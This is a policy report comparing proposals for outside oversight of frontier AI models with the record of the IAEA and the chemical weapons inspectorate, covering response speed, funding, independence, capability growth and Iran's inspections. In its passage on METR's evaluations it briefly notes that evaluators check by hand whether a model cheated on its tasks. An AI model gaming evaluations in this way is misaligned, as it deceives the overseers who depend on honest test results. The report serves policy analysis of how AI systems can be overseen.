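# Can an IAEA-style Agency or a Private Standards Body Oversee AI? The Record of Earlier Bodies

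## What is proposed for AI, and three tests for an oversight body

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, build these models. For most of the industry's short history, they tested their own models and decided what to report. In the summer of 2026, the heads of three of these companies each published a plan for outside oversight modeled on existing institutions.

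Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and open the technology to countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). One of his models for the forum is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected civil nuclear sites for decades. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* for an American standards body funded mostly by industry and patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator of American brokers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, preferred in *Policy on the AI Exponential* a federal regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which the government could block or reverse the release of a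 model that fails its safety tests.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that all three want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and that all would leave smaller models alone. They disagree on whether the government should have the final say. Because the templates are real institutions with long histories, there is evidence of how such bodies behave, which is more useful than the analogy alone.

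### Four jobs and three legal forms

Oversight covers four jobs. The first is writing the rules. The second is verifying, by inspection, testing or audit, whether a company has kept them. The third is deciding what follows from the finding, such as whether a product may go on sale. The fourth is punishing a breach with a fine, a withdrawn licence or a market access sanction, which shuts a firm or its product out of a market it needs.

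One body rarely does all four. In Britain, most cars more than three years old need a yearly inspection. The transport department writes the standard for brakes and tyres, and a private garage checks the car against it. The licensing agency refuses road tax to a car without a valid certificate, and a court fines the owner who drives it anyway. The garage only verifies, and has no power to change the standard or fine its customers.

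The same split appears in the AI proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared a policy document from OpenAI with the framework that Anthropic published eight days later. Both provide for outside assessment, but OpenAI's evaluator cannot stop a deployment, whereas under Anthropic's framework the government can. An evaluator may still do some good when no authority can block a release, since a bad report embarrasses the developer, but the developer remains free to release the model. The term "standards body" is similarly ambiguous, because all standards bodies write technical rules but only some also check or enforce them.

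An oversight body can take one of three legal forms. States can create an intergovernmental agency by agreement, fund it, and decide what its staff may do on their territory. Companies or professionals can set up a purely private body, whose power over its members comes from contracts, reputation or pressure from customers. The third form, between these two, is a private body with a government agency as its supervisor. This is usually a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which the industry funds and which writes and enforces rules for its members. The supervisor approves those rules and can overrule them. FINRA, for example, is an SRO supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

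The SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that it is the only federal agency with such authority, but that is probably too strong, because the federal energy regulator has a comparable statutory role over NERC, the private body that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid. Neither arrangement was designed for AI developers, so a binding AI version would most likely need an act of Congress, or at least a generous reading of securities law.

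An institution's form and the job it does vary independently, which is one reason the analogies mislead. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorted forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions into seven models by function, among them scientific consensus-building, the enforcement of standards and the distribution of benefits. Altman's forum would cover at least three of the seven, since it would combine expert analysis, accepted standards and access to the technology. Calling it "an IAEA for AI" therefore gives little indication of which jobs it would do well.

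### Speed, resourcing and independence

Three tests make bodies as different as a nuclear inspectorate and a brokers' regulator comparable.

The first test is speed, because the proposers themselves stress it. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that, at the summit in Delhi, Altman wanted an IAEA-like body above all for its "ability to rapidly respond to change and circumstances". Response time here means the time from the event that showed a rule was needed to the day the rule became binding. A committee vote or published draft does not end the response time, because a company may lawfully ignore the text until it is binding.

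Choosing the starting point takes more judgment. Amodei regards Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities on its own, as the clearest proof that frontier models endanger cybersecurity. Anthropic announced that ability in April 2026. In June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. On this view, the response time for a rule on AI and cybersecurity is measured from April 2026. Someone who thinks earlier models were warning enough would measure from an earlier date and get a longer response time for the same rule.

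Governments can also act quickly without a rule. In June a Commerce Department order briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, as SiliconANGLE noted. The order came within weeks, but an order to one company gives the others no standard to meet, and it is not counted in response time.

Rules made quickly are not always good, and Amodei, who wants more speed, grants that governments often have sound reasons to move slowly, given the powers they hold. The investor David Sacks, who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, objects to a different kind of delay. In an exchange that Fortune (2026) covered in August, he warned that a regulator would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Such queues are a real drawback, but they depend on how many people and machines the body has for the work and have little to do with how fast it changes its rules.

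The resourcing test compares an overseer's budget and staff with the number and wealth of the entities it oversees. A budget that would be ample for overseeing a dozen small laboratories may be too small for overseeing a handful of the world's richest companies. An AI overseer would have few firms to watch, but it would need engineers like theirs and a lot of compute, the chips and processing time on which AI models run. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, and adds that such expertise has increasingly moved into private firms.

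METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, says that limited capacity makes it skip some releases. One of its standard evaluations takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs themselves should take about a day, and the rest of the time goes on setting up access, repairing broken tasks and checking by hand whether the model cheated. In the summer of 2026, METR still had no published result for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. METR can leave such gaps because its evaluations are voluntary, but a body whose approval a company needs before release could not.

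Independence, the last test, depends on who pays the body, who appoints and who can dismiss its leaders, and who can refuse it access. The danger is capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. On payment, the Council on Foreign Relations article draws a parallel with credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers of the securities they rate and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. It also notes that FINRA's rules give public governors a majority over industry representatives, but that critics still worry about public governors' own conflicts of interest. Capture can also favour some companies over others. Axios reported the fear that the largest developers, which already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, would end up with rules that keep smaller rivals out.

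Access is easy to overlook, but an organisation can be honest, well funded and free of industry appointees and still see only what a company chooses to show it. METR reviewed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), received data on training, compute and unreleased models and interviewed staff. That is unusually deep access. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers, which may well be true. Still, the public has to take METR's judgment on trust, as METR concedes.

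An oversight body needs substantial funding, but taking it from industry can make the body less independent. Hassabis wants industry money because talent and large-scale testing are expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that AI companies help pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who define "safe" and "tested". It is uncertain whether this separation would last, but the proposal at least correctly identifies the conflict of interest as lying in who pays for writing the rules, rather than in all of the body's spending.

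The same article raises two problems that the three tests only partly cover. Test results on a frontier model may be national security secrets, and foreign governments may refuse to accept an American, industry-funded body as an arbiter.

### The pace an AI overseer has to match

How quickly an oversight body needs to respond depends partly on how often the leading AI model changes. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026 it counted how long each leading model had stayed on top. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 leaders up to June 2026, and their median time on top was about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

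Suppose a rule becomes binding two years after the event that triggered it. This figure is an assumption, and a conservative one compared with the "several years" that Amodei allows for Congress to act. From 29 February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took the lead, to 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro did, 16 leads ended in 784 days, an average of 49 days each. The average matters more than the median for a count over a long period, but here the two agree. At that rate, the leading model would change about fifteen times (730 / 49 = 14.9) before the rule became binding.

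Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so fifteen is a high estimate if only clear improvements should count. If every lead lasted as long as o1's, there would still be seven changes in two years. The number would fall to two only if every lead lasted as long as GPT-4's.

A count of leaders also doesn't show how much each one improved on the last. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Its table lists GPT-5 at 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 in April 2026, which works out to 16 points a year. If a rule took two years to adopt, the best score would rise by some 30 points in that time, nearly three times the difference between those two models.

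The tests also become less useful as models improve, which matters more to an overseer than the ranking does. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved its measurements to an enlarged set of tasks. On 8 May, 99 days later, it added a notice that results at the upper end had become unreliable. A set with longer tasks followed only in November. On a separate suite of 37 benchmarks, the forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that GPT-5.5 had saturated four, and that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, scored at least 98 per cent on ten. Some harder tests remained difficult for longer. In July Epoch AI saw little evidence that models learn from experience when they play a complex board game repeatedly. But on MirrorCode, a new benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs from scratch, the best model scored 56 per cent within about two weeks of the launch.

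METR's own measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long human experts need for each task and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take human experts two hours, however long the model runs. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. At that pace, the horizon would double six times in two years, a 64-fold increase.

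Several caveats apply to that factor. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable on the task set it used until November, and in March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

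The tasks are also mostly tidy software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter, and that at OpenAI they grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's November update, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), lends him some support. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

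If the true doubling time were eight months, two years would bring a factor of 8 instead of 64. That large difference matters more for forecasting AI's economic effects than for overseeing AI. Progress has been fastest on tasks with a clear measure of success, which include breaking into computer systems, one of the dangers regulators most want to test for. The pace may also be rising. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks in October 2026 was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae.

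An overseer does not need fifteen new rules in two years, because a duty to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons still applies when another company takes the lead. The list of tests, the pass mark, and the threshold that separates frontier models from the rest do go out of date. Hassabis would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. At the seven-week rate, the lead would still change about twice between revisions, and his review of up to 30 days could take up more than half of an average lead. A body whose technical staff can decide to change its tests might cope with these delays. If each new test had to go through the full two-year procedure, the body would be examining models with tests written for systems from some fifteen changes of leader earlier.

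## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection, reform and budget

The IAEA, one of Altman's models for an AI forum, is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in July 1957 and gave it the tasks of helping states use nuclear energy and checking that they do not use that help for military purposes. The agency carries out the second task through safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and surveillance. Its staff can change some parts of this system on their own authority, but other parts change only when governments agree, often one at a time. This difference explains much about how quickly the agency has acted.

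### From declaration to referral

The obligation to accept safeguards comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in March 1970. Membership of the agency alone does not impose it. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, covering all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The five voluntarily admit inspectors to selected facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials.

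Under a comprehensive agreement, the state first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each facility, so that inspectors know where material enters and how it can leave. Plant operators then record every transfer, and the state sends the IAEA regular accounts.

Inspectors check these accounts against what is in the plant. They compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If a container's seal is intact and the footage is complete, inspectors can rely on the last measurement. Otherwise, they have to measure the material again.

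The agency uses two standards to decide how much missing material it must be able to detect, and how quickly. The first, the significant quantity, is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is this isotope; natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent.) The second, the timeliness goal, is the period within which the agency wants to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. It is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

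A state's technical abilities also affect how often inspectors come. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material and estimate how long each would take. Two years or less counts as near term, and five years or more as long term. The agency then concentrates on quick routes and on those that involve plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

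Each year the agency draws conclusions about the states where it applies safeguards. For 2024 it could do so for 175 of 190 states, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The conclusions differ in strength. Energy Jobline (2025), which reposted the agency's breakdown, lists 61 states for which the agency could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use, because it was still looking for undeclared activities. It could draw only the same limited conclusion for another 31, because they had not accepted the wider inspection rules introduced after 1991. Subtracting these two groups, the five nuclear-weapon states and the three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves 75 states with the strongest conclusion, that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use.

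When inspectors report a breach, it goes to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it reports this to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly under Article XII.C of the Statute. The Board can cut off the agency's technical assistance and suspend a state's privileges of membership, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. Of the four jobs of oversight, the agency does the verification and its Board decides what the findings mean, while serious punishment is left to the Security Council.

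### What material accounting can miss

Material accounting resembles the reconciliation of a bank statement. The books imply how much material a plant should hold at the end of a period, and a physical inventory establishes how much it does hold. The difference is material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,000 kg in spent fuel and ships 6,900 kg. At the end of the year, the operator measures 560 kg in the plant. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is then 500 + 7,000 − 6,900 − 560 = 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

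A result of 40 kg would be alarming if the measurements were perfect, but the plutonium arrives inside intensely radioactive fuel, and the operator can measure it only by dissolving the fuel in acid, sampling the liquid and estimating the volume in the tank. The agency has long expected a measurement error of 1 per cent at such a plant. On 7,000 kg, that is 70 kg, or nearly nine significant quantities of 8 kg each.

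If those 70 kg are one standard deviation of the MUF and the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant from which nothing has been diverted would still show a gap of 40 kg or more, in either direction, in 57 per cent of years. Inspectors who accept a false alarm in one year in twenty have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 115 kg. If the operator diverts 40 kg, the probability of an alarm is about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing. If the operator diverts 8 kg, enough for one bomb, it is about 6 per cent. Only a diversion of some 230 kg, nearly 29 significant quantities, would set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time.

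The example assumes that most of the error is systematic. A badly calibrated tank gives the same wrong reading for every batch, so the error grows with throughput, whereas random errors partly cancel out. More frequent inventories make sudden theft easier to detect. A month's throughput is about 583 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than 6 kg, so a sudden theft of 40 kg would stand out. But an operator could still take 40 kg over a year by removing about 3.3 kg a month.

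Large accounting gaps do occur without theft. In 2003 Japan disclosed that about 200 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at its Tokai reprocessing plant after 25 years of operation. It later attributed most of the shortfall to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay. The explanation is plausible, and the agency found no evidence of diversion, but accounting alone could not have shown whether any plutonium had been diverted.

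This is why inspectors add containment and surveillance. Plutonium can leave a plant only through a limited number of doors, hatches and pipes. Cameras and radiation detectors at these points can reveal that a container has left by an undeclared route, even if it holds too little plutonium to show up in the annual balance. Anyone diverting plutonium therefore has to defeat the surveillance as well as falsify the books. But cameras can't measure the amount of material, so if one fails, inspectors have to rely on measuring the stock, with the same 1 per cent error. Both accounting and surveillance also require the agency to know where the plant is.

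### Speed: consent, one state at a time

The agency adopted its first safeguards rules in January 1961, more than three years after it was founded. They covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, and only where a state had volunteered or a supplier had made inspection a condition of sale. The Board extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964, to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel production in 1968. A state that built a plant with its own technology could still keep inspectors out.

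The NPT closed that gap for its members. A committee of governments began negotiating a model for the comprehensive agreement in June 1970, and the Board approved the model in April 1971. Finland's agreement, the first to bind a state, entered into force in February 1972, eleven years after the first limited rules. However, no single event in 1961 had shown that those rules were inadequate. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, is a more defensible starting point for measuring the response time, because it convinced many in Washington that only a general treaty would stop the spread of the bomb. Measured from that test, the response took seven years and four months. Drafting the model agreement took less than one of those years, and negotiating and ratifying the treaty took most of the rest.

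The weakness of the new system later became clear in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement and whose declared sites inspectors regularly visited. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the agency much wider rights in Iraq, and that summer inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The accounts of declared material had shown no sign of it. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors knew well, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and the inspectors had not entered.

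One reform followed within months, in February 1992, when the Board asked states to submit the design of a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. Until then, they had to do so only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report on Iran. The new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, changed a technical annex to the existing agreements and needed no new treaty, though each state still had to accept the change.

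Access to undeclared places was much harder to obtain. In 1993 the agency's staff began a reform programme, called "93+2" because it was meant to take two years. By 1995 they had separated the measures they could introduce under existing powers from those that needed new legal authority. Governments then negotiated over the second group, and the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, five years and ten months after it had declared Iraq in breach of its obligations.

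A state with an Additional Protocol must tell the agency about much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to clean away completely.

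Like the comprehensive agreement, the protocol is a template, and it binds a state only once that state has signed its own version and brought it into force. The time between the discovery of July 1991 and the response to it therefore differs from state to state.

| Where the protocol became binding | Date | Time since July 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, the first state | December 1997 | 6 years 5 months |
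| The European Union's members at the time | April 2004 | 12 years 9 months |
| United States | January 2009 | 17 years 6 months |
| 47 states with safeguards but no protocol in force | still open in June 2025 | about 34 years |

Even the six years and five months in the first row is a long time by the standards of AI. If each leading model stays in the lead for seven weeks, the lead would change about 48 times in that period. By the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt were among those without one.

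Smaller corrections have met the same obstacle. Many states with hardly any nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual inspection procedures. In 2005 the Board decided that the standard text suspended too much, since it exempted these states even from sending an initial report on their material and removed the agency's right to inspect. Nearly twenty years later, 13 states still had the old text. The agency no longer draws conclusions about such states, which account for the 15 missing from its 2024 results.

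The agency can be slow to change even the rules it has authority to change itself, so governments are not to blame for every delay. In 2019 it began to revise its method for ranking the routes a state could take to a bomb. It finished the project in 2023 and adopted the internal procedure in 2024. The change took five years even though it altered no state's rights or obligations. Staff had to standardise their estimates, build new software and consult the states concerned, and they were presumably also wary of being accused of treating some countries more harshly than others.

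Getting states' consent was slow, but it led to wide coverage. By mid-2025, all but three of the non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had brought a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force. If the Board had tried to impose a stricter system in 1971, it would probably have covered fewer countries.

### Resourcing: more plants on a nearly flat budget

The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its regular budget in the mid-2020s has been between €400 million and €450 million a year. Safeguards receive around €160 million of that, somewhat less than two fifths, and the rest goes to nuclear safety, technical support and administration. The agency employs about 2,500 people, of whom roughly 300 are inspectors. Safeguards spending averages about €120,000 per location, but an enrichment plant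 takes up far more of the money than a hospital with a little uranium.

Governments have long kept the budget tight. From the mid-1980s until 2003 they held it to zero real growth, raising it for inflation and little else, while the agency had to take on the successor states of the Soviet Union, the aftermath in Iraq and the Additional Protocol. In 2003 members agreed to a real increase for safeguards, but growth since then has mostly been near zero. Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, expects the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

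This pressure affected the new method for planning inspections, which the IAEA says had to stay within the department's existing resources. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of the states where the agency applied the method, and rose slightly for only a few. This may well be a better use of inspectors, since it shifts their effort towards more dangerous material. But when a budget cannot grow, outsiders cannot easily tell a gain in efficiency from a forced saving.

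The agency depends on voluntary contributions for urgent tasks. The additional inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran cost €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million (44 per cent) came from outside the regular budget. According to the IAEA, the pledges in hand at the end of August 2025 would have lasted until January 2026. Donors who can stop paying within months have some influence over how long such work continues, even if they never use it.

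Members also pay their regular dues late. The United States, which owes about a quarter of the regular budget, usually pays towards the end of the year because its financial year begins in October. AllMind, whose machine-made summaries deserve some caution, reported a shortfall of roughly €135 million in overdue contributions in late 2025, large enough to threaten operations and salaries. That would be about 30 per cent of a year's regular budget. Under the Statute, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount due for the previous two years, so a large payer can cause a cash crisis long before it risks any penalty.

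### Independence: the Board, the Director General and the inspectors

The states that the agency inspects also govern it. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members, chiefly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and these are mostly the same states every time. The General Conference, in which all members sit, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Governors vote on instructions from their capitals. A simple majority can find a country in non-compliance, and no state has a veto on the Board, but a permanent member of the Security Council can later veto action there.

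The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference. Under the Statute, the Director General and staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government and must keep industrial secrets. Members promise not to influence them. These rules are strong for an international body, but they do not remove every conflict of interest. Rafael Grossi, the Director General since 2019, ran for UN Secretary-General in 2026 while he was reporting on Iran. A candidate for that post needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN* put Grossi second in a preliminary poll and mentioned concerns that he was too close to Donald Trump, reservations in China, and Iran's complaints of bias. There is no evidence that the candidacy changed his reports, but an overseer would be better protected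 if its head did not need the support of governments affected by its findings.

Governments can also use money to put pressure on the agency. Citing declassified American documents, Iran's mission in Vienna claimed in June 2026 that the United States had threatened the agency's budget to prevent Israel's full suspension after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* repeats the claim without assessing the documents. The public record gives some support to the general point about financial pressure. When the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation in 1982, the United States walked out and withheld its contributions until the following year.

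The inspected state can control inspections more directly by refusing individual inspectors. The agency proposes names, and the state may object to any of them, at the start or years later, without giving a reason. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, but the rejected inspector stays out in the meantime. The rule protects states against spies, but it also allows a government to remove the inspectors who know its programme best.

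Refusal doesn't always stop the agency from finding a breach. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's chemists dated its samples and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to cooperate but did not impose sanctions until 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. Verification worked in this case, but governments did not act on it in time.

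### Iran, 2023 to 2026

Iran tests all of these arrangements. It had already reduced the agency's access before the war. In February 2021 it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified, and modified Code 3.1. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops where it made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core team by Grossi's estimate. The safeguards agreement formally permitted this, and Grossi could only protest. A year later, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi* still listed Iran's exclusion of enrichment experts among the unresolved disputes.

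Ordinary inspections still produced detailed results. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced uranium enriched to that level.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over an older matter, its failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

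Inspectors then made a partial return. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi told the Board on 19 November that inspectors had visited many of the facilities the war had left intact (IAEA, 2025). The next day the Board passed a resolution asking for detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli forces attacked again, and inspections stopped once more.

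Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. By early June 2026 the agency had returned to only one, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and had no information about the state of the others. It does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors have had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Such images can show damage or traffic, but not how much uranium is inside. In a July 2025 letter cited in IAEA (2025), the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month.

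Enforcement was also slow. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that under Article XII.C the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but the provision sets no deadline. By ABP Live's count, the Board put off the report in September and November 2025 and in March 2026. On 10 June 2026 it again left the timing open in a resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which has the same title as the agency's report on Iran. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. On 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the finding, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. In the earlier Iranian case, the Board had taken a little over four months, from September 2005 to February 2006.

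The Board delayed partly to give Iran more chances to cooperate, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States published under Sonia Farrey's name. Waiting was a reasonable risk in the summer of 2025, when talks were still possible, and the Cairo agreement briefly seemed to justify it. By September 2026 the four governments had gained little by waiting.

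The referral may not achieve much. In 2006 the Security Council followed the Board's report with binding demands and several rounds of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the report, and they can veto any new measure in the Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely and quotes a joint statement in which Iran, Russia and China said the decision "lacks a legal basis". The earlier sanctions are formally back in force because the Council failed to extend their suspension in 2025. Iran has still not reopened its sites.

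Iran gives several reasons for its refusal. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible", and in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) he endorsed Russia's position. Iranian officials also accuse Grossi of passing information about their sites to the United States and Israel. On 15 November 2026 Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, suggested the inspection request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

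The fear that an inspection report might help an enemy choose targets is understandable in a country at war, but Iran has offered no public proof that Grossi passed on secrets. Its safety argument also has a weakness, because inspectors went to Bushehr even though attacks struck its grounds in 2026, while Iran kept them out of undamaged facilities elsewhere. The agency maintains that no technical or safety reason prevents a visit to the bombed sites, and that the safeguards agreement has no provision for suspension. Iran has a stronger complaint about fairness. Grossi has said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but the agency has not condemned the two governments that did, one of which is its largest contributor.

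By late 2026 the agency was asking less of Iran. Its November report urged the country to consider "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). On 19 November Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

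By early December 2026, inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for almost eighteen months. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it has been unable to check. Grossi told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is little evidence of whether Iran has moved any uranium. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure the whole stock again, because no seals or cameras have tracked it since June 2025.

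## The chemical weapons inspectorate: an international body that inspects private industry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, is the body most like the IAEA, and its designers modelled it on that agency (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). It oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 member states. The OPCW is especially relevant to AI because most of its routine inspections take place in the factories of private companies with trade secrets to protect.

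The OPCW's largest achievement is disarmament. By July 2023 its members had destroyed the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, while inspectors watched. Its other long-term task is to check that the civilian chemical industry does not make new chemical weapons.

### A ban based on purpose, with lists for the inspectors

The Convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and amounts that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, and it applies whether or not the chemical is on a list. A waterworks may buy chlorine by the tonne to treat water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army intends to put it in a bomb.

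Inspectors can't visit every place that handles poisonous chemicals, so an annex sorts those of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and Schedule 3 lists those that industry makes in bulk. Large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also accept inspection, because many could switch to making more dangerous ones.

| Group | Example | Plants open to routine inspection |
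|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | All declared facilities; a state may hold one tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | For most chemicals, those handling over 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Those making over 200 tonnes a year |
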